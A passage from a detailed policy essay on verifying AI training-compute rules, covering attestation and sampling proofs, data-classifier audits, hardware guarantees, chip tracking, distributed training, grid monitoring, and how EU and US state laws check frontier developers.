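A developer could also bind itself to limits before the run starts, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call an ex-ante attestation. The developer publishes the limits, which might include total FLOP, number of steps, type of training and the hash of a data filter. It then adds the hash of these limits to its commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and the description of a training step.

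Each proof of a training step then includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), where F(t) must not exceed F_max

Here f(t) is the compute used in step t, which the program calculates from the private description. If each step takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the limit is 4 × 10^25, the total reaches the limit after a million steps, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for the next one. The check adds almost no computation to the proof, because it needs only one addition and one comparison.

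Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a developer could not exceed such a limit without breaking the proof system. Their claim would be true if the developer proved every step, but in their design the developer proves only a sample. Between the proved steps, the total is reliable only if the published record is complete.

Understating compute leaves other traces, and each has a proposed check that adds little overhead. If the model is larger than declared, its weights or gradients won't match the declared structure. Extra steps produce extra messages between servers, which the network taps can count. To find extra data, the auditor picks random steps and asks the developer to show that the inputs belong to the committed dataset. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, the chance that Q such requests all miss the extra data is α^−Q.

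| Data used, compared with the declared amount | Requests needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2 |
| Twice as much | 7 |
| 10% more | 49 |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with about $14 million for proving 1,000 complete steps. Rules about the content of data or the details of a method would need the denser sampling, because breaking them leaves no such obvious traces. Counting steps also relies on messages between servers, since the taps can't capture traffic inside a server.

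### How much of the data does a classifier flag?

Suppose a rule allows weapons-related material in at most 1% of training documents, and the parties agree on a public classifier to identify it. The auditor picks 100,000 documents at random from the committed dataset. The developer runs the classifier on them and proves how many it flagged, without revealing the documents.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use Hoeffding's inequality to draw a conclusion about the whole dataset. For n random samples, the chance that the true share exceeds the observed share by more than the following margin is at most δ:

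margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If n is 100,000 and δ is one in a million, the margin is

√(13.8 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0083

or 0.83 percentage points. If the classifier flags 100 of the documents, or 0.1%, the auditor can conclude that it would flag at most 0.93% of the dataset, so the developer passes. If it flags 200, the upper limit is 1.03% and the developer fails, even though the true share is probably close to 0.2%.

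This margin is so wide because the same formula has to cover datasets in which the classifier would flag half the documents. When the sample contains no flagged documents, a direct calculation does much better. If the true share is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^100,000. Setting this to one in a million gives

p ≈ 13.8 / 100,000 ≈ 0.014%

which is 60 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin. An exact calculation also helps when the sample contains some flagged documents. For 100 of them, it gives an upper limit of about 0.16% instead of 0.93%. The choice of formula matters most for strict rules. To show that the share is below 0.1%, even with a clean sample, Hoeffding's inequality requires 6.9 million documents, whereas the direct calculation requires about 13,800.

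Both calculations give an upper limit on the share of documents that the classifier flags, which may differ greatly from the share that is harmful. If the classifier recognises 90% of harmful documents, a clean sample of 100,000 means that at most about 0.015% of the dataset is harmful. If it recognises only 10%, the limit rises to 0.14%. If it never recognises the form the harmful documents are in, they could make up 5% of the dataset and a sample of any size would still be clean. The classifier could also flag an ordinary chemistry textbook, which would count against an honest developer. Because the classifier is public, the developer can run it on the whole dataset beforehand and remove whatever it flags. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the developer applied the filter, but weaker evidence that the filter removed the harmful documents.

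Limits on shares are a poor defence against deliberate poisoning because even a tiny share can be a lot of text. In a dataset the size of Llama's, 0.014% would be about 2.2 billion tokens if the documents were of similar length.

Some judgements need an expert or a laboratory test instead of a classifier. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied proofs about computations that depend on such outside answers. They showed, in a standard theoretical model, that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations, but can if the source signs each answer. A panel of experts could therefore sign its verdict on each sampled document, and the developer could prove to a regulator that the signed verdicts met the limit without revealing the documents to the regulator. The experts would still have to see the documents, and their mistakes would carry over into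 the proof.

### Evaluations during training

The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues also describes how chips could require a safety test. When a run reached a set amount of compute, the guarantee processor would pause it until the model had taken an agreed automatic evaluation. If the model showed no dangerous abilities, training would continue. Otherwise the developer would have to run more tests or add safeguards. Chips used to serve models to users could also block any large model without a receipt showing that it had passed.

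The program has to confirm that the score belongs to these weights and this test. One way is to run the test in a trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier research on safety benchmarks that did this, so that outsiders could confirm which model was tested and under what conditions, and check that nobody had changed the results. A developer who has seen a test could train the model to pass it, so the 2024 report suggests keeping some tests secret. The developer and the evaluator would each send encrypted files to a secure processor, which would release only the result.

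If tests are scheduled only by compute, a whole stage of training can fall between two of them. One stage of Tülu 405B's post-training took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/20,000 of the compute between tests scheduled every 10^25 FLOP. The rule should therefore also require a test of the final weights, and another after any further training.

A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A program can confirm that the model scored 12%, but not whether it would have scored 60% with better instructions. Aarne and Petrie think that limits on measured abilities would in principle be more robust than limits on compute, but that they would be technically difficult, because the tests would have to work even if a developer was determined to defeat them.

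### Licences and updates

If the guarantee processor controls the chips, a failed test can stop the training as well as deny the developer a certificate. But a program that blocks training has to meet a much higher standard, because it must give the right answer for any workload that anyone might run in future. With verification, as the 2024 report points out, developers can arrange their work to make compliance easy to show. Of the four rules in the table, only the compute cap seems simple enough to use for blocking.

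Under a licensing system, people make the harder judgements. A licence is a signed message that allows a chip to do certain work for a limited time. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring one for very large training runs and granting it only after an audit. The issuer revokes it by not renewing it. *Resourced Authority* combines slow human review of the evidence with fast enforcement by the chip. The reviewers sign a licence that specifies the model, the limit and the period, and the chip then enforces the limit without contacting anyone.

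The rules also need updating, if only to fix bugs. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. With seven parties and k = 5, any five can change the rules and any three can block a change. Larger changes could require more signatures than small adjustments. To make sure operators install an update, each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may run. An operator whose chip has a three-month licence could then delay the update by at most three months.

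Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine against them. They say a veto takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. In the example, if a state with two votes refused to sign, the other five parties could still pass an update.

Aarne and Petrie would prefer that every member of a small group of major states sign each update. No state could then impose a rule on another, but the state most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules could become. A refusal to sign could also do great damage, because each update would expire after a few months and the chips would then lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of the states extend the current rules. But states that had just agreed to stricter rules could then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Chips could guard against this by attesting to the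 version they run, and signing devices could number their signatures so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions unnoticed.

### Who controls the controls?

Whoever holds the signing keys has great power. A government that issued a separate licence for each chip could deny them to a company it disliked. A group of states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by a rival, with a rule that didn't name the rival.

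Aarne and Petrie also describe a state that finds a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any rule change. The rules would still bind every other state. They think even the possibility of this could make blocking rules unacceptable to major states. Agreements that only verify compliance carry less of this risk, because the other parties can stop complying as soon as they discover the violation.

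One proposed safeguard makes restrictions hard to add and permission easy to get. All the major states would have to approve a new rule, but a licence from any one of them would be enough to keep a chip running. Disabling someone's chips would then require all of them to refuse a licence. The drawback is that a single lenient state could keep a violator's chips running.

Another safeguard is to guarantee chip owners a permanent minimum of free use. The 2024 report describes chips that by default exchange data with others only very slowly. An owner could join some of them into a fast cluster, exempt from other rules, as long as its total speed stayed below a limit. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation would need ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a limit near that size would not affect most users but would still make such a run impractical on one cluster. Regulators would have to set the limit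 lower if better training methods made small runs more dangerous, or if developers found ways to combine many clusters over slow connections. But because nobody could revoke the guarantee, a security flaw in the minimum rules could remain on any chip whose owner refused to update it.

Aarne and Petrie would also keep these controls off personal devices. They consider a one-way system in which rules could only become looser. This would protect users from new restrictions, but it would have to start very strict, since nobody could tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

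### What exists so far

Some automatic checks already work as research systems. Xia and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs for a privacy-protecting training method. At each step, the developer proves that it limited the influence of every example and added the declared amount of random noise. This rule can be checked automatically because it is already mathematical. In ZkAudit, a system described by Allen and colleagues, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a function computed on the committed data and weights, which is close to what the data rule needs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly ties proofs of fine-tuning to the origin of the data and to a stated policy.

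PyTorch and Nvidia's software can already produce static compute graphs, but these tools don't test whether the graph a developer declares is true. Petrie and Aarne consider trustworthy dynamic logging the most important breakthrough to aim for. They estimate that the description language and its checks would take about 20 person-years, and tools to translate existing code another four.

The hardware is further behind its original schedule. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The longer report from the same month mentioned work on a demonstration device that was not meant to be fully secure, made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called the devices conceptual. It recommended working on simpler measures in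 parallel, namely licences that chips can check offline and limits on which chips may work together. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also treated the full system as a proposal.

Signed updates use familiar cryptography, and Petrie and Aarne briefly sketch the code for counting signatures, but the institutions that would hold the keys don't exist. The system for ex-ante attestation doesn't exist either, and it depends on the same unbuilt proofs as the rest of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan.

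## How could a verifier know that no training was left out?

An automatic check can establish that every run on a developer's list stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But a rule against training any model above 10^26 FLOP also covers unlisted runs, so the verifier needs evidence that the list is complete. Even a perfect proof about twelve listed runs would not show whether a thirteenth took place in another building. The hardware guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose have a similar limit, because they would cover only a particular set of devices.

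### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims:

1. The declared work happened as declared.
2. The declared work has the properties that the rule requires.
3. The developer has declared all large-scale work in its known data centres.
4. There are no hidden data centres, or hidden collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

The first two concern the declarations, and the last two concern completeness. If all four are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place.

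A cheater needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will probably choose the weakest. If the checks have a 95%, 90%, 95% and 20% chance of catching a violation, the whole scheme has only about a 20% chance of catching the cheater. Spending more on the first check would make almost no difference.

Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. Measurement error could hide anything smaller, and checking for it would intrude on ordinary computer owners. A developer could also combine a small violation in a known data centre with another in a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the rule's threshold.

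### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a group of similar methods that could, in principle, cover all four claims on its own. The table puts the last three layers in one row because they all rely on people.

| Layer | 1. Work happened as declared | 2. Work has the required properties | 3. Known sites accounted for | 4. No hidden sites |
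|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each job | Signed test results | A complete set of signed records | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic compared with the declared work | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Traffic compared with the declared work | Tracking of chips, or servers locked to the rules |
| Physical sensors | Repeats of sampled work on trusted chips | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Power and other readings compared with the declared work | Tracking of chips, or servers locked to the rules |
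| Whistleblowers; interviews; national intelligence | Researchers and engineers | Researchers and engineers | Data-centre managers and engineers | Builders, suppliers and purchasing staff |

The fourth column is the hardest to fill with technology. A chip that blocks forbidden work helps against hidden sites only if every relevant chip has this feature. States would first have to use inspectors and satellite images to monitor chip factories and track down older chips.

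The six layers are also not fully independent. The taps and the sensors could both rely on the same trusted chips for testing and the same tracking system for finding hidden sites. A state that kept a violation within a small, loyal team would weaken all three layers that rely on people, although its rivals might still intercept communications or break into its computers.

### An account for one site

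For the third claim, a verifier can balance a data centre's capacity against its declared work. Here is an account in chip-hours for an invented site with 100,000 H100s over 30 days:

| Item | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 million | 100% |
| Training that the verifier has checked | 43.2 million | 60% |
| Serving users, also checked | 18.0 million | 25% |
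| Idle time and repairs, confirmed by power meters | 7.2 million | 10% |
| **Remainder** | **3.6 million** | **5%** |
| Part of the remainder within known measurement error | 2.2 million | 3% |
| Part with no explanation at all | 1.4 million | 2% |

It is tempting to subtract the measurement error and report that only 2% is missing. But a developer that knew the size of the error could hide work inside it, so the verifier has to allow for the possibility that the whole 5% went into training. In BF16 at 40% utilisation, that would be

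3.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 13% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the same gap appeared every month, a hidden run could pass 10^25 FLOP in two months and match Llama's training compute in less than eight. In the faster FP8 format, at the same utilisation, it could pass 10^25 FLOP in one month.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say such an account aims to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Whether a 5% gap is acceptable therefore depends on the rule. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the hidden run would need about 20 months in BF16 or 10 in FP8, which gives the verifier time to investigate. Under a limit of 10^25, the account is close to useless because the run would take a tenth as long. A 5% gap also matters more as data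 centres grow, because 5% of a million chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP a month.

The figure of 43.2 million chip-hours for checked training assumes that the chips ran at the declared 40% utilisation. The verifier can repeat parts of the run to confirm that the developer performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but not how long the chips took. If the developer's software reached 45% utilisation, the run needed only 38.4 million chip-hours. The developer could then have used the other 4.8 million, more than the remainder in the table, for secret work.

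Baker and colleagues would have the verifier deal with this by assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice. An honest developer with less efficient software would then seem to have hours missing, so they suggest giving it technical help to improve. Alternatively, the verifier could estimate the operations from power readings, or count only the hours when those readings match the declared job. All three methods leave a margin of error, and Baker and colleagues think checks from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared compute.

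If a gap remains, the verifier would first ask the developer to explain it, then sample that site's work more heavily. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off the chips during the investigation.

### Training spread over many small sites

The fourth claim is easiest to check when the hidden site would have to be huge, because a frontier data centre shows up in satellite images and electricity records. Distributed training weakens this check. Chips normally exchange results at every step, which requires extremely fast links. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

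*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated how far a developer could get this way without registering any of its sites. The simulation used the strictest threshold Rahman found in the literature, which comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The simulated runs could last up to two years, over connections of 100 megabits a second.

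| Compute reached | Unregistered sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient single-site run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The first run slightly exceeded its target.) A registration threshold is a weak barrier to training runs of up to about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, because many companies could afford $31 million and none of the 34 sites would have to register.

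Above that, the last column matters more. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so a large run trains it on far more text than is efficient. Going from 625 sites to 4,706 costs more than eight times as much, but it improves the result only as much as using 1.75 times the compute in an efficient run would.

These figures only weakly support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match the frontier models of the time. Even the $3.8 billion network would match an efficient run of only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the compute that Rahman cites for GPT-5. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for models trained on somewhat more text than is efficient, but this model would be trained on about 50 times the efficient amount.

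The larger figures are also extrapolations. The biggest published run of the kind Rahman modelled, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Methods may improve, which would make the threshold even weaker.

As a remedy, Rahman proposes that owners also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more. Inspectors would have many more sites that they could find, though distributed training would still be possible.

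### Searching the electricity grid

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity data could reveal such sites in the United States. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, which is roughly as much as 20 American homes. That practically rules out an ordinary house, but about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

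A site with its own meter would still stand out among them because it runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit all of these. A power company in British Columbia has already used data from meters and local lines to find people stealing electricity to grow cannabis, and it reduced annual theft by over 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those sites used about as much power as 16 H100s.

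The data would not directly reveal a hidden site that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumed that the business would have to use at least five times as much power as the site, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts. Inspectors would have to visit these at random.

By the same formula as for sampling training steps, visiting 2.3% of the hosts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 130 hidden sites. That comes to about 5,400 visits over two years. A larger run is easier to catch because it needs more sites:

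| Size of the hidden run | Sites with 16 chips each | Inspections per year for a 95% chance | Inspections per year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A limit of 10^26 FLOP therefore looks enforceable, while a limit of 10^25 would take a very large inspection force. The figures in the table are for inspectors who always recognise a hidden site when they visit one. If they missed half, they would need about twice as many visits.

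Parshall's estimate of 131 sites for 10^26 FLOP is far lower than Rahman's 4,706. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, with connections ten times as fast and no limit on memory. With the memory limit, which Parshall describes as part of MIRI's draft, the estimate rises to 298. If Rahman's figure were right, the same formula would give only about 75 inspections a year, so the number of inspections needed depends heavily on how well training works when it is distributed over ordinary connections.

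Two of Parshall's other assumptions matter more for treaties. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power, which could be a large gap. Parshall estimates that a single-site run of 10^27 FLOP over two years would draw about 32 megawatts. Of the roughly fifty American industrial sites large enough to conceal such a run, about half supply their own electricity. The method also assumes that grid data is trustworthy. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company, but a government breaking a treaty could falsify the data it gives to other states.

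### Keeping track of the chips

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record the chips as they leave the factory and then monitor them through inspections and cameras, or by having each chip report its location. Distributed training doesn't avoid this tracking, because it also needs these chips, and it needs more of them because it is less efficient.

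Many chips have already escaped this kind of control. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines how to locate chips after export. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026). That piece quotes an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, because researchers have to infer the total from detected cases. If 450,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, they could together perform about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a month.

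CSET judged location checks by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning (GPS) did not.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

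The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Rahman adds that many chips already in use lack the firmware for these checks, so they would stay outside the system for the rest of their useful lives.

CSET compared the costs of physical inspections and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, but Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up leads. Inspections require staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US agency that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources.

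The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check. In November 2026, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them. The bill also allows inspections or statements by the company, so companies might not have to use pings.

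Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act would do little to show that no training was left out. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers only chips that someone exports or moves within a foreign country, so it would miss chips that never left the United States. To count every chip, states would need a central registry of who owns which chips. IAPS and Rahman both recommend combining such a registry with location checks. If thousands of registered chips stopped responding to these checks, the verifier would know that something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone.

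### What insiders know

People can give evidence for all four claims without new technology. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, electricians, suppliers and maintenance staff, and distributed training needs such people at every site. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 sites would keep one or two technicians busy.

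Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme could work even if the employer was watching its staff. All relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, for the same length of time, so that a visit would not reveal who had reported something. There they could read the parts of the employer's declaration that concerned their own work and say whether they were true. An engineer might notice that a cluster she works on is missing, even if she does not know what it is for. The parties would agree in advance which questions the verifier could ask, to protect trade secrets.

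Interviews could also expose people who didn't intend to report anything, because their stories might not match. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. International nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them on their own.

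It is hard to say how reliable any of this would be. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but not very effective against states, which can select loyal staff and punish those who talk. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more engineering work. Still, a state would need people to defeat the technical checks, perhaps by altering chips or breaking seals, and any of them could report it.

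### Rules that need fewer checks

A verifier can skip some of the four checks if the rule is narrow enough. The simplest case is a cap on how many AI chips a company or state may own. The cap applies however the owner uses the chips, so Baker and colleagues would require only a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden chips. The search is still the hardest of the four checks, but the verifier doesn't have to inspect any models, datasets or code.

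A positive rule, such as a promise to serve customers with a particular model and not a cheaper one, needs only the first check. For a ban on certain kinds of training, the verifier must examine the declared training and also look for hidden sites. For most of the work of serving users, it only has to confirm that the work is not training, either by classifying it from outside or by grouping the chips behind connections too slow for large-scale training. This shortcut is becoming less safe because developers increasingly use existing models to write training text for new ones, and the chips that do this run the model in the same way as when they serve users. A rule about what goes into a new model would have to cover that work too.

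## Which level does a given law or agreement need?

A verifier needs less evidence to check a narrow rule than a broad one, and the laws in force in December 2026 are narrow. The two main ones, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers to describe their own work but not to provide technical proof of how they trained a model.

### What the laws require

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two compute thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious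 incidents and keep the model secure.

According to PPC Land, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of expecting it to. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk. Providers can't avoid the rules by distilling a model, because the distilled version's total includes the compute used to train the original.

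A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both thresholds are thousands of times the compute used in the Tülu post-training stage described earlier.

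Only the Commission can enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But evaluating a finished model shows what it can do, not how much compute was used to train it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so a large run that never led to a product might fall outside the rules.

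*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid it by changing the number format. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a requirement that covers some models the EU's definition might miss. However, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report a compute figure, and it creates no power to audit or inspect a training run.

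New York's RAISE Act will be similar. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not compute. It also lets the new oversight office ask for more information, so the office could probably add a compute figure without a new law.

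Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from transparency to verification. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether the company follows the law's rules on safety frameworks and publication. They get access to whatever they reasonably need, though the company can make them read it on site and limit their notes. The bill doesn't require auditors to measure training compute, but they may have to ask about it to find out which models the rules cover.

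| Law | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Duty to report compute | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with the method | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | No | No audit or inspection power | $1 million per violation |
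| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | No, unless the office adds one | No audit or inspection power | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | 10^26 operations | Not part of the audit's stated scope | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below all the American ones.

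Three proposals in the US Congress could add stronger checks, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a regulator could demand evidence about training before giving it. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access to training itself, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes examiners inside the companies, similar to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. An on-site examiner could watch a run in progress, which no published framework allows an outsider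 to do.

### A duty to report large runs

For a domestic reporting duty, usage accounting is enough, because the regulator uses the report only to decide which developers to examine more closely. A developer would submit both compute estimates described earlier. The regulator would compare them with a cloud provider's bills or, if the developer owns its data centres, with chip purchases and electricity bills. These records already exist, so the main extra cost is staff time.

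The margin of error matters only near the threshold. If estimates are accurate to within 30%, as the Commission requires, an honest developer whose true total is above 10^26 FLOP will always get an estimate above 7 × 10^25. A regulator could therefore require a report for any estimate above 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A few developers whose true totals are below 10^26 would also have to report, which seems a minor burden.

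Cloud providers could help without seeing any code or data. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. To catch customers who use several companies, providers would have to share their totals with each other or with the regulator.

Records kept by the developer are a deterrent only if lying is expensive. Suppose a hidden run has a 20% chance of being discovered. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of hiding it is $200,000, only 0.2% of a $100 million training budget. With a fine of up to 3% of turnover, the expected cost for a company that earns €10 billion a year is up to €60 million. A company that hid a run in California might commit several violations and would also damage its reputation, but the American fines still look too low to support a system based on self-reporting.

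Insiders make discovery more likely, but SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who noticed an unreported cluster probably wouldn't qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Usage accounting wouldn't show how a developer with its own data centres had divided its chips between training and serving users, and it would miss a run at an unlisted site. The regulator has to trust whoever keeps the records, and in the worst case that is the developer. The regulator should therefore also be able to order a transcript audit of a particular run when the figures don't add up, though it would rarely need to.

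### A promise to leave out certain data

Suppose a company announces that it trained its new model without any material on making biological weapons. In California, if that claim is false, it might break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A false claim about leaving out copyrighted novels probably wouldn't, since it has nothing to do with such risks. Outsiders can compare either claim with the summary of training content that the EU requires, but the provider writes that summary itself.

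The cheapest check that would justify much confidence is a transcript audit with a commitment to the data. An auditor samples the committed dataset for forbidden material and repeats a small part of the run. The commitment costs almost nothing. If compute accounts for nearly all of the budget of a $100 million run, repeating 1% of it would cost about $1 million, plus storage and the auditor's time.

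This supports a promise of "very little" but not of "none". If the classifier flags none of 100,000 sampled documents, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag less than about 0.003% of the dataset. The 0.014% limit calculated earlier is higher because it allows only a one-in-a-million chance of error. Neither limit is zero, and a 1% repeat would probably miss extra data confined to a few steps. To support "none", the company would need a record of every step, like the one Liu and Sharma's system produces, which would slow training.

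I expect most companies would do better to change the promise to "We removed everything that this public classifier flags, and trained only on what was left." An auditor can test that claim fairly easily. It is also more honest, because no company has read all of its training data.

The audit wouldn't prove anything about paraphrases, what the model picked up from text that an older model wrote, or training after the last audited checkpoint. The public would have to trust the auditor and whoever built the classifier. The auditor would also see a lot of secret material. A company that can't accept that much disclosure could have the repeats done on an isolated cluster, or wait for zero-knowledge proofs.

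### Evaluations during training

A licence might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities after every 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need ten tests, including one at the end. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, a decision that may come after training is over. It doesn't require tests at set amounts of compute.

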